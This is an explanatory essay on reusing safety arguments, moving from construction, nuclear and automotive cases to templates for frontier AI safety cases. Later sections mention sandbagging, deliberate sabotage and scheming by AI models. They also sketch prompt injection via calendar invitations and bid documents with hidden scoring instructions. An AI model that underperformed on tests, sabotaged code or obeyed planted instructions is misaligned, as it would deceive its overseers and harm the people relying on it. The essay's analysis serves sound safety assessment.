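*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) calls a document an "enabling device" when it allows work to begin. A building contract might require a safety plan before the contractor can enter the site. The contractor submits the plan, the client accepts it, and work starts. Everyone may then believe the contractor has dealt with the risks, although nobody has yet done more than write about them.

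A contractor has a strong incentive to copy an old safety plan when the client will accept it. If a new plan takes three days to write and a copied one takes an hour, writing a new one takes almost three extra days and brings no benefit that the client will notice. Even an honest contractor who cares about safety may choose the copy. The client could remove the incentive by rejecting plans that do not fit the site, but would need someone who knows the site and has time to read them.

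Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest how such documents become detached from the risks they cover. Writing an assumption down can make it seem more real. A plan can satisfy people's need to solve a problem without solving it. Managers may eventually manage the document instead of the problem, for example by counting overdue plans but not remaining hazards. The paper is theoretical, so these mechanisms are plausible but not measured. They are consistent with the Australian insulation scheme, one of the cases of probative blindness, in which officials completed a risk register that left out workplace safety.

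### Plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control

The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure the public about dangers nobody knows how to control. His book *Mission Improbable* (1999) covers such plans for large oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war.

Before 1989, oil companies had an approved plan for dealing with a very large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, although nobody had ever cleaned up a spill of that size in open water. That year the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Crews recovered only a small part of it. Two decades later, companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico made similarly confident claims in their spill plans.

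An organisation that wants permission for a dangerous activity has to show that it is in control, and officials who want to grant permission need something to justify doing so. When neither has relevant experience, the plan becomes a way to persuade an audience, though Clarke did not think the planners were simply lying. Clarke also noticed that planners often compared an unfamiliar disaster with a familiar one, such as a nuclear attack with a natural disaster. This resembles a comparison argument, except that the planners had never seen the event they were planning for and could not check whether the comparison was valid.

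His account is most convincing for rare disasters. Many generic plans are not fantasy documents, because they cover routine problems that organisations already know how to handle. A hospital that plans for a power cut, for example, has probably had one before and can test its generators, so the staff will find out fairly soon if the plan is bad.

### Safety work that accumulates

Boilerplate may also persist because organisations find it easier to add safety paperwork than to remove it. Managers appear responsible when they add a form after an accident, but may be blamed for the next accident if they remove one. Rae and colleagues (2018) called the result safety clutter, which they defined as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out "in the name of safety" but that do not make operational work safer (quoted in Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025, *Decluttering Safety*).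 Clutter can come from duplication, or from applying a precaution to jobs that do not need it.

Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people to find out what the Australian construction industry considers clutter. Nine worked for contractors, and the others came from clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. One contractor described a company that had installed tracking devices in its vehicles, so it could locate and contact every driver at any time, but still made drivers fill in an older form about their journeys. Nobody had asked whether the form was still useful.

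Other interviewees explained how one document leads to another. Australian builders write "safe work method statements", which set out how workers will do a dangerous job safely. A union representative described one of 32 pages and said it was hard to remember anything after the first few. An employers' representative mentioned statements of 60 to 90 pages that nobody read. Because nobody read them, companies introduced a short card for workers to complete before each task. The card covered much the same hazards as the long statement, but the companies kept both.

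An author who copies a long safety statement has little reason to cut the parts that do not apply, since including an irrelevant hazard rarely gets anyone into trouble and leaving out a relevant one might. Boilerplate therefore probably makes documents longer as they move between sites. The added length can make them less useful, because workers who learn that most of the text does not concern them are likely to stop reading before they reach the part that does.

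The interviews are good evidence of what frustrates people in the industry, but weaker evidence of which paperwork is clutter, meaning that it does nothing for safety, because a worker cannot easily tell whether a particular form helps. If a card helps one worker in a thousand to notice a missing guard rail, the other 999 may reasonably think it wasted their time. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested what happens when organisations remove supposed clutter, and warn that organisations might remove something that protects people.

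### Audits that check the process

Audits can fail to expose copied documents because many auditors check whether an organisation followed its procedure, not whether the document is right. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening in practice. He said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate and suited to the circumstances. Haddon-Cave made the same criticism of military audits.

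An assessment that describes another building could pass an audit that checks only whether it is complete and was signed on time. To discover the mistake, the auditor would have to visit the building or talk to someone who works there, which takes more time and knowledge.

More audits can create more paperwork. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that nearly every client now sent an external auditor, so the company had four or five a year. Each auditor had a different idea of what the company's safety system should contain, and the company kept rewriting its documents to satisfy them. Changes in the text of annual reports often meant that something had happened to the company, but changes in this contractor's documents might only have meant that a new auditor had visited.

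### Copying that does no harm

Inquiries and interviews cannot reveal how dangerous copying is without a base rate, which here means the share of all sites that use copied documents, including those where nothing goes wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 similar sites, ten of them have a serious accident in a given year, and investigators find copied risk assessments at six of the ten. This sounds like strong evidence against copying, but it is compatible with two very different situations:

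| | Copying is common | Copying is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with copied assessments | 600 | 200 |
| Accidents at those sites | 6 (1%) | 6 (3%) |
| Sites with their own assessments | 400 | 800 |
| Accidents at those sites | 4 (1%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Suppose there were ten accidents across 1,000 sites, six of them at sites with copied assessments. If 600 sites used copied assessments, accidents were equally likely with and without copying. If only 200 did, accidents were six times as likely at the sites with copied assessments. Investigators who looked only at the accidents would see the same evidence in both cases.

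Nobody knows how common boilerplate is in safety cases or workplace risk assessments. A regulator could estimate this by collecting assessments from a random sample of sites and using software to look for shared text. Serious accidents are too rare to compare in a small sample, so the regulator could instead send experienced inspectors to the same sites, without showing them the assessments, and count the hazards each assessment omitted.

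## When does reusing a safety argument make systems safer?

Reusing a safety argument can pass on lessons that a new team would otherwise overlook. It can also help the team see what its own argument is missing, and leave more time to study whatever is new. These benefits depend on somebody still examining the new setting.

An engineer who writes a safety argument from scratch has to remember the lessons of past accidents, including some from other countries or decades ago. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of External Hazards for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), a reactor design that Chinese and French companies proposed for Britain includes additional cooling and power systems because of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. Any site that adopted the design would get these systems, even if nobody on its team had studied Fukushima. A copied list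 of hazards can help in the same way, and in the earlier worked example it removed about nine-tenths of the risk.

The fault-tree experiments also support reuse in one respect, because people gave too little weight to causes that were missing from the tree. A template with more branches should therefore help engineers think of more causes. If an author forgets a subject, a form also leaves an empty box, unlike text written from scratch, and a reviewer can notice it without being an expert.

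Safety work is also expensive enough for the savings to matter. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that verification evidence for safety-critical software costs more than $100 per line of code, and up to $1,000 for highly critical uses. At those rates, a company that could properly reuse the evidence for 5,000 lines would save at least half a million dollars.

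Reusing a safety argument makes a system safer only if the company uses the time saved for more safety work. Suppose a team has 100 days to write a safety case and the routine parts take 80, leaving 20 for hazards specific to the site. If copying the routine parts from an earlier case reduces that work to 20 days, the team has 80 days for the site. But if a manager then cuts the schedule to 40 days, the team is back to 20 days for the site, and the safety case costs less but is no better.

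Copying a form that reveals nothing about local hazards can still make a site safer if it saves enough time for a survey of the site and that time is spent on the survey.

### Templates that expose gaps

Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, tried Hawkins and Kelly's catalogue of software argument templates on two real projects, a driverless vehicle and an aircraft system. They wanted to know whether developers could easily use the templates and whether the templates would suit any safety-critical software. They also wanted the arguments to focus on how software could contribute to hazards, and they wanted readers to be able to judge easily whether an argument was good enough.

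The templates divide a software project into levels, such as the overall architecture, the detailed design and the source code. Engineers have to provide evidence on the same four points at every level:

- The software meets its safety requirements.
- Those requirements suit this level of the design, and engineers can trace them back to the level above.
- The design work has not introduced dangerous errors.
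- Engineers have worked out what could go wrong at this level and dealt with it.

The vehicle was the Wildcat, a prototype BAE Systems had adapted from an all-terrain vehicle. It followed a route by GPS, and when it lost the signal it estimated its position from its motion sensors. These estimates become less accurate over time, so in a long tunnel the Wildcat could hit an object it had already detected and planned to avoid.

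The researchers had a safety requirement that if the vehicle lost GPS, it should keep to its last good path until the signal returned. The requirement did not specify whether software, hardware or both should do this. But the template has a blank for how the software could contribute to the hazard, and the researchers realised they had never stated this clearly. They wrote that the software might fail to plan a safe path when the signal was lost or blocked.

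They could then set more precise software requirements, such as stopping the vehicle after 30 seconds without a signal. They also noted that this would create a new danger, because a stopped vehicle might fall into enemy hands.

The aircraft software consisted mainly of a controller, which ran the system, and a safety monitor, which blocked any critical command that would break a set of safety rules. The developers planned to test the complete software against those rules and to analyse the source code mathematically. For the detailed design in between, they had only unit tests, which compared each piece of the monitor with its design specification. If a designer had misread a safety rule, the specification would be wrong and the software could still pass every unit test.

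The template exposed this gap early in development, when it was cheaper to fix. It also drew attention to the search for new ways the software could fail, which the developers had carried out only for the overall architecture, and not very systematically.

These discoveries were useful, but Hawkins and Kelly were two of the four researchers who judged the trial, so they were partly assessing their own catalogue. The aircraft's developers provided some outside support, saying the exercise had shown them that much of their attention went to general checks that did not address any specific way the software could contribute to a hazard. Nobody built the same arguments without the templates, so we cannot tell how many of the gaps a careful team would have found anyway.

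The people who worked on the Wildcat had never used the templates before and had little experience of safety cases. Their success suggests that the templates are fairly easy to learn, although their work covered only one part of one hazard. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that users needed clearer instructions, especially for large and complex systems.

Both projects also began with hazards that engineers had identified by other means. The templates helped people connect the software to those hazards and find weak evidence. Neither project tested whether a template helps people discover hazards the engineers had missed.

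### Fleets of similar reactors

People in Britain's nuclear industry often complain that companies and regulators repeat too much work. The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributes much of this to regulation. Fingleton wants the planning system to avoid "excessive and duplicative project-by-project analysis" and to make it easier to build fleets of similar reactors.

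This criticism is about planning permission and is not a call for copied safety cases. Fingleton has a separate complaint about safety cases, which is close to Haddon-Cave's. He thinks they have become a paper exercise for getting the regulator's approval and should go back to being documents for the operator's own use.

Building a fleet of identical reactors can improve safety as well as lower costs. Ten identical reactors provide ten years' experience of their design each year, compared with one year's experience per design if all ten were different. A fault at one also alerts the operators of the other nine. But identical reactors can share an undiscovered fault, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did, and they stand on different ground, so hazards can differ between sites.

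Fingleton says he does not intend to weaken nuclear safety and expects simpler processes to improve it. This is plausible, because inspectors who do not have to read the same analysis twice have more time for other work. But readers cannot easily check the evidence for this prediction. The review's main text does not cite the consultation responses or the material behind its case studies, partly because Fingleton wanted people to speak openly.

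One of his proposals would let developers pay into a nature fund instead of carrying out long studies of how to reduce harm to wildlife at each site. This might work well for wildlife, since a new habitat in one place can partly make up for a loss in another. The same reasoning would not apply to reactor safety, because better flood defences at one plant do not protect people living near another.

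The government said in March 2026 that it would implement all of the review's recommendations by the end of 2027, according to S&P Global. Any effect on safety will take much longer to measure.

### Assessing the reactor first and the site later

British regulators separate the reusable part of a nuclear safety case from the part that depends on the site. In a generic design assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency examine a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The Environment Agency's *Statement of findings on initial assessment of General Nuclear System's UK HPR1000* says that regulators have the most influence at this early stage.

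The UK HPR1000 is the British version of a reactor at Fangchenggang in China. Its developers planned to build it at Bradwell in Essex, according to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*. In the generic assessment, which began in 2017, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation first examined the main claims about the reactor's safety, then the arguments for them, and finally the evidence (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2022).

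Regulators can settle only some questions about external hazards in advance, because dangers from outside the plant, such as floods, earthquakes and extreme weather, differ from site to site. The developers therefore defined a "generic site envelope", a set of limits meant to cover the British sites where the reactor might be built. For each hazard, they used either the most severe value among the candidate sites or the best available data. They compared this with the value for the Chinese plant and generally designed for the more severe of the two.

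Suppose, using invented figures, that the Chinese plant can operate in air temperatures from −5°C to 42°C and the British envelope runs from −15°C to 38°C. The British design then has to cope with temperatures from −15°C to 42°C. The Chinese plant's higher upper limit gives the British design four degrees to spare in hot weather. But the Chinese design doesn't cover temperatures below −5°C, so the engineers have to check how colder air would affect the equipment.

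The regulator followed this matter through several stages:

1. In its early assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation noted that the developers had left some external hazards for site licensing. It asked them to show that the design could, in principle, cope with those hazards too. It also wanted them to resolve whether the envelope was suitable.
2. In January 2022 the Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted the envelope as adequate. It recorded ten remaining matters on external hazards for the future operator to deal with.
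3. It postponed its final judgement on whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable until the developers had adapted the design to a real site.

The site also has to be checked against the envelope. The developers had assumed that the final site would fall within it, according to the Environment Agency's *Independent dose assessment of General Nuclear System's UK HPR1000*. If floods at the chosen site could exceed the envelope's limit, the generic safety case could still be accurate, but it would not cover the site.

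The Office for Nuclear Regulation passed on 243 matters across all subjects. The developers also made 95 design changes as a result of the assessment, which would benefit every later site. An Environment Agency report, *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design*, adds that the future operator must have arrangements to manage the environmental matters and assumptions it inherits.

This is good evidence that a generic assessment can improve a design and record what it leaves out. It is weaker evidence that operators address all of those omissions, because no UK HPR1000 is operating in Britain.

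Hinkley Point C in Somerset, which uses a different reactor, has gone further. Its generic safety case covered the main features of a single reactor unit but left out some matters to do with external hazards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation later assessed external hazards in the site's own safety report. So the second assessment does happen, but this alone doesn't show how many hazards it catches that the generic one missed.

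### Parts that come with written assumptions

Makers of vehicle parts have a similar problem, because they often design a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Šljivo (2018) explains in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* that the developer has to make assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever installs the part has to confirm that those assumptions are true of the actual vehicle.

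Engineers can write these assumptions as a contract, which has two halves:

if assumption A holds in the surroundings, the part guarantees behaviour G

If A is false, the guarantee lapses. The part may still work, but the contract gives nobody a reason to think so.

One of Šljivo's examples is software that estimates how much fuel is left in a truck, modelled on a system in Scania trucks. If the gauge reads too high, the driver could run out of fuel on a motorway. Šljivo and colleagues give a contract for a component of this kind. It guarantees an estimate within 2% of the true value if four assumptions hold:

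- The sensor's reading is between 0 and 5.
- The reading is wrong by no more than 10%.
- The sensor never gives three or more faulty readings in a row.
- A setting, such as the size of the tank, is between 230 and 1,000.

Suppose a manufacturer puts the software into two trucks that differ only in their sensors. The first truck's sensor is wrong by at most 8%, so all four assumptions hold and the engineers can reuse the simulation results that support the guarantee. The second truck has a cheaper sensor that can be wrong by 15%, so the same results no longer support the guarantee. The engineers have to fit a better sensor or run new tests. The gauge might still meet the requirement, which allows an error of 5%, but the engineers cannot tell from the old results.

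A contract like this might have saved the first Ariane 5. If the Ariane 4 engineers had written down the limit on the horizontal bias as an assumption for every later user to confirm, somebody would have had to compare that limit with Ariane 5's flight path.

Šljivo and colleagues tried their method on the software that controls the arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle that sometimes works near pedestrians. One component moves the arm to a set position automatically. The analysis of this component covered only some of the ways its inputs could fail. It covered cases where the signal that starts the movement never arrives or arrives when it should not, but not cases where the signal has the wrong value.

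The contract includes this limit. Engineers can reuse the analysis in another machine only if no other kinds of failure can reach the component's inputs. Otherwise, they have to extend the analysis or add something that stops those failures from reaching the inputs.

Hawkins and Kelly's template has no equivalent safeguard for its assumption about the list of hazards. The contract requires engineers to check, for each new machine, whether the list of failures is long enough. This is practical because a signal can fail in only a few broad ways, such as being late, missing or wrong. A contract covering everything that could go wrong on a building site would be much harder to write.

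The trial is encouraging, but it tested only feasibility. Šljivo and colleagues tried their own method on a simplified model, without access to the real software, and could not fully establish that their description of the failures was correct and complete. They had also found the method easier to use on a simpler system, where they could assume everyone had considered the same failures. They warn that if a contract leaves out an assumption, engineers might wrongly reuse evidence, which could give them false confidence in an unsafe system.

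Writing a part for reuse also takes extra work. Šljivo mentions experience suggesting that a software package must be reused at least three times before that work is worthwhile. The method therefore makes most sense for parts a company expects to sell for many different vehicles.

### What the successful cases have in common

In the nuclear and component examples, engineers wrote down where the old argument stopped applying, in a form the next team could check. Kelly and McDermid likewise asked for notes on where not to use a template. This condition has the best support. Ariane 5 shows what can happen when it isn't met, and the wheel loader shows that engineers can meet it in a realistic design.

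Recording a problem is not enough if the next team can dismiss it, as the Ministry of Defence's team did with the Nimrod's fuel hazard. Formally, handing over that open hazard was very similar to passing 243 unresolved matters to a future reactor operator.

The important difference is that a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), says that each stage's safety case should identify the key assumptions to carry forward, and that a satisfactory safety case should exist before stages such as construction and operation begin. But the power to refuse helps only if somebody reads the evidence first, which the Nimrod's independent adviser failed to do.

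Somebody also has to look for hazards in the new setting, because none of these methods does that automatically. The software templates started from an existing hazard analysis, the reactor needs a separate assessment of its site, and the maker of a fuel gauge cannot know every danger in the finished truck. Support for this condition comes mostly from logic and from accidents where nobody looked, because none of the trials compared teams that searched for new hazards with teams that did not.

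The claim with the least evidence is that reuse gives engineers more time for new hazards. The aircraft developers said they had learned from the templates which of their activities mattered most for safety, and Fingleton expects simpler regulation to let people concentrate on what matters. But neither the software trials nor the review measured how engineers spent the time they saved.

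## What do templates for AI safety cases settle in advance?

Templates for AI safety cases leave the test results blank, but they usually settle which categories of risk a developer considers and how to define them. A developer who uses a template can therefore easily miss a hazard outside those categories.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, sets out one of the first detailed templates. Developers can use it to argue that a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because, even without safeguards, it is not capable enough to help with them. This is called an inability argument. A developer could instead argue that safeguards stop a capable model from doing harm, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. Goemans and colleagues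 chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers already relied on it, often without spelling it out. They call the template a proof of concept and warn that it does not guarantee safety.

The template uses a simpler notation than GSN, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Whenever Goemans and colleagues split a broad claim into narrower ones, or use a test as a proxy for a real ability, they add a side claim that the step is sound. The developer has to support five of these eight side claims, and the other three are assumptions without evidence. This is still an improvement on the ready-made assumption about hazards in Hawkins and Kelly's software template. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways a claim could be false despite the evidence.

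To see where a hazard could be missed, suppose a developer fills in the template for a chatbot that answers staff questions at small firms, then a year later gives the chatbot a tool that scans a firm's network for faults.

### Which risks and attacks count

The argument starts from the broadest claim, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues did not quantify "unacceptable", because they thought nobody could yet measure AI risks reliably enough. They then divide the claim into areas of risk, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer has to add any other areas, show that the list is adequate, and show that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

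The rest of the template covers only cyberattacks, which it defines as malicious activity. An accident, such as the chatbot deleting a firm's customer records, belongs in a different part of the safety case. A developer with a template for cyberattacks but none for accidents might never write that part.

The developer also has to describe how it will release the model. This matters because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A broad description gives reviewers little to check hazards against. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes an early sketch of an inability argument for a widely deployed model that many users interact with in an open-ended way. That description fits a general chatbot, but it would not prompt anyone to think about small firms' networks. The sketch was only an illustration, and the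 researchers did not claim that such a safety case would be sufficient.

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios and tests the model on them. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer supplies plans for monitoring, for revising the safety case, and for taking the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could occur faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

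One of the three unsupported assumptions is that every attack is either conventional or novel. Goemans and colleagues treat this as logically true because the two are opposites, but their definitions leave a gap. Conventional attacks use techniques that are well understood and "currently observed", while novel ones use "currently unknown methods". A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition. A developer who copied the definitions would repeat this gap, though it would be easy to fix by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional.

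Each conventional scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to choose the other scenarios and justify the choice, for example with risk research by outside experts. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with the government.

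One safety case template calls for developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if the same tasks are difficult for models and people. But a model might fail at a task that amateurs find easy and succeed at one they find hard, and then the scenarios that are easiest for people would be the wrong ones to test.

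The chatbot's developer could also leave out the scenario that matters most for small firms, in which an attacker tricks the chatbot into misusing its access to a firm's network rather than asking it for help to attack a power station. If that scenario is not on the list, the developer will not write a test for it.

The definition of help also excludes some hazards. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. A model gives "uplift" only if it raises an attacker to a higher tier. If a criminal with five years' experience used the chatbot to attack 1,000 firms instead of ten but became no more skilled, that would not count as uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and say future work should cover larger or more frequent attacks, as well as attacks by AI systems acting on their own.

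### From scenarios to test scores

The developer cannot let an amateur attack a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the person or model has to find hidden text in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. The developer supplies the exercises and the score that would be worrying.

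Suppose technical non-experts using the chatbot solve eight of 40 exercises on average, and cybersecurity apprentices, the next tier up, solve 12. The developer can then truthfully claim that the chatbot did not raise the non-experts to the apprentices' level on these exercises.

This result may be weak evidence about the risk of an attack on a small firm. The attacker might need to notice that a former employee's account still works, or to write a convincing message to the bookkeeper. If the exercises test neither skill, the chatbot could be dangerously good at both and still score low.

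Goemans and colleagues therefore require evidence, from experiments or expert opinion, that the proxy tasks predict real-world ability. They warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and that separate scores might not capture how skills combine. Volunteers in an experiment may also be less determined than real criminals. However, the template assumes, without evidence, that if the tasks are adequately chosen and scored, nothing else about them matters.

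### Tools that arrive later

In these exercises, the model can work alone, get hints from an evaluator, or help people attempt the tasks. The developer chooses the methods and has to justify the choice.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Good testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on similar tasks. The score could be too low because the testers did not try hard enough, or because the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The template covers these two reasons, and the third unsupported assumption is that no others are important.

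Under the template's definitions, testers have fallen short only if they did less than they could reasonably foresee an attacker doing. A tool that nobody foresaw therefore counts neither as a failure by the testers nor as the model hiding something. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public rankings of AI agents to learn about new techniques, and setting the score that counts as worrying low enough to leave a margin for improvements.

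Suppose the chatbot's new network scanner helps the same technical non-experts solve 15 exercises instead of 8. They now do better than the apprentices, who solved 12. The original score still accurately describes the chatbot without the scanner, but it no longer supports the claim about the product on sale.

The developer would discover this only by repeating the tests. The template requires a plan for revising the safety case when the context changes, but puts it under the claim about novel attacks. A careful developer could plan to retest after every new tool. Another might plan to respond only to new kinds of attack, and that plan wouldn't lead to a retest if the scanner just made ordinary attacks easier.

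Goemans and colleagues also point out that their template treats each claim as true or false, whereas a developer will be more confident in some than in others. If an argument depends on ten claims, and a developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%, assuming the errors are independent. If one of the claims were false, the argument would no longer show that the model was safe, though the model would not necessarily be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about whether a safety analysis is complete as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

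Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, at a firm it calls Robot-Corp. Part of the case is an argument that the agent cannot deliberately sabotage the firm's code. The researchers expect to remove that argument from any future version.

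This safety case also settles by definition what a misaligned AI would need to cause unacceptable harm through scheming. It rests on the claim that the AI must have both top human-level stealth and basic awareness of its situation. The researchers list the objection that an AI without such awareness could still do harm. They also assume that their three-part definition of awareness is complete. If the claim or the definition is wrong, a model could fail every test for awareness and still be dangerous.

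### A library of reusable parts

In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposed a broader framework in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and found that no more than about a tenth connected a safety case's claims to monitoring after release. Many of the studies also claimed that a system was no worse than another without establishing whether the other was safe.

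Their framework lets developers build safety cases by combining types of claim, argument and evidence. The main types of claim are:

| Type of claim | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose |
| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as an earlier version or another system |
| Constrained | The system is safe with certain users, data or tasks |
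| Envelope-constrained | The system is safe within tested limits, and stops or hands over to a person outside them |
| Control-based | Outside restrictions, such as a list of approved tools, keep the system safe |
| Intrinsic | The model's own limits or trained behaviour keep it safe |

The framework has six types of argument and seven types of evidence. A developer can argue that several safeguards work together, that the system is no worse than another, that the risk is below a limit, that engineers have found and removed the cause of a failure, that something restricts the system's abilities, or that the system follows a recognised standard. The evidence can be tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records from real use, or studies of a model's internal workings. The types can overlap, and Lee and colleagues do not expect every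 safety case to fit neatly into one type of argument and one type of evidence.

Constrained claims are particularly useful for reuse. One example is the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees give it text from internal sources. If another company wants to use the system with customers' emails, a reviewer can see immediately that the old claim does not cover this. Šljivo and colleagues' contracts for vehicle parts work similarly.

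Lee and colleagues also want developers to move whole modules between systems. A module might contain the argument that a model cannot reach the internet. The next team would keep the structure, with "only the specific claim instantiation and evidence artefacts substituted". This saves work, but the team could miss a hazard that arises from combining two modules, even if each was sound in its original system. Suppose one module contains the claim that an assistant receives no outside data, and another contains the claim that it uses only approved tools. If the approved tools include a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, an attacker could send the assistant instructions in an invitation.

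Some of Lee and colleagues' example arguments resemble the comparison arguments that engineers use for physical systems. In one, developers infer that a new diagnostic tool is safe because hospitals have used a similar one safely for two years and only the interface has changed. But a new interface can create a new hazard, for instance if doctors no longer see a warning that the tool is unsure. Lee and colleagues caution that such comparisons weaken as systems or settings diverge, and they require developers to justify the similarity.

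Their provisions for updates are more detailed than those in the cyber template. A developer has to say in advance which changes will require new checks, and has to label its evidence with a date and a system version. After an update, the developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that safety scores have not worsened significantly, and that measurements from real use remain within set limits.

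Comparing scores can miss a real increase in failures. If the old version fails two of 100 safety tests and the new one fails five, the difference is not statistically significant with so few tests, even though the true failure rate may have more than doubled. A better method, which Lee and colleagues include elsewhere in the framework, is to set the largest acceptable increase beforehand and show with enough data that the real increase is smaller. Neither method would reveal a hazard that the tests do not cover, such as one created by a new tool.

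### Objections from safety engineers

Some safety researchers think AI safety cases have borrowed the name and notation of traditional safety cases but left out much of the work behind them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that "Safety cases are not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules." They were criticising a 2024 proposal by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen to turn safety arguments into firm standards, and they do not discuss Lee and colleagues' framework. They think a safety case is valuable because developers have to argue for safety in a particular context, and that fixed rules would take that away.

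They also criticise the cyber template directly, because it offers evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument linking the two. The objection is fair, since even a developer with an excellent monitoring plan has to explain why monitoring would catch a new kind of attack before it did serious harm.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases begin too late. Developers build a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing seriously wrong. In aviation, by comparison, engineers make decisions throughout an aircraft's development to reduce the chance of harm, rather than relying on the fact that it didn't crash during tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to describe the system and its setting first, identify the hazards, and then reduce the risks during training, release and use. They think the safety case should grow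 out of this work and continue until the developer retires the system.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) offers some support for this, because a structured hazard analysis identified several possible causes of harm that a published AI safety-case sketch had not made explicit.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety argument about two hazards: a model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model only appearing to share its developers' aims. They include evidence from development, release and later use, which the cyber template mostly does not. But they took both hazards from earlier work on AI safety rather than from analysing a particular deployment. Their example therefore shows how to control known hazards throughout a system's life, but not how to discover hazards specific to a new setting.

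Goemans and colleagues could reply that they never offered a complete safety case. They suggest structured hazard analysis for the overall list of risks, say that a real safety case should describe the deployment in more detail, and accept that decisions before release matter too. Lee and colleagues have a different defence, because they describe a pattern as "not a fixed template but a worked composition" of claims, arguments and evidence for a particular kind of problem. Developers can combine patterns and revise each one separately, so the framework is much more flexible than a set of rules.

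They also think that nobody can list all of an AI system's hazards before using it, because developers discover some of its abilities only through testing. In one of their patterns, developers investigate each newly discovered risk, reduce it and test again. Feakins and colleagues also want hazard analysis to continue throughout a system's life, so the two groups disagree less than their wording suggests.

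This defence answers the objection that templates are too rigid better than the objection that they miss hazards. In Lee and colleagues' plan, a separate risk assessment identifies the hazards, and developers use its results to choose their claims. If that assessment misses a hazard, a flexible pattern may not reveal it.

### Trials from 2026

Lee and colleagues tried their framework on a pilot system for assessing bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. There is no correct score to compare with, so the researchers argued that a person and the AI together were at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pair 2.8% of the time, both below the 5% limit.

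From this, Lee and colleagues concluded that organisations could safely adopt the AI reviewer, but the evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. If each bid counts once, the difference between 3.0% and 2.8% is less than half a bid in 200. Reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The researchers defined risk to include security, privacy and fairness, but published figures only for inconsistency.

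The AI reviewer also creates a hazard that two human reviewers do not, because a bidder could hide an instruction in its documents telling the AI to give the bid a high score. Lee and colleagues mention attacks of this kind in their general discussion of AI, but the measurements they describe for the pilot cover agreement, fairness and the quality of the reviewers' reasons. Their template helped them compare the new process with the old one, but a comparison based on what the two share can easily miss a hazard that only the new one has.

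Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, worked in the order that Feakins and colleagues recommend. They studied SimLingo, an experimental driving model that uses camera images and follows written instructions. They thought earlier safety cases for self-driving cars were unsuitable because those cases did not cover hazards from passengers' instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it.

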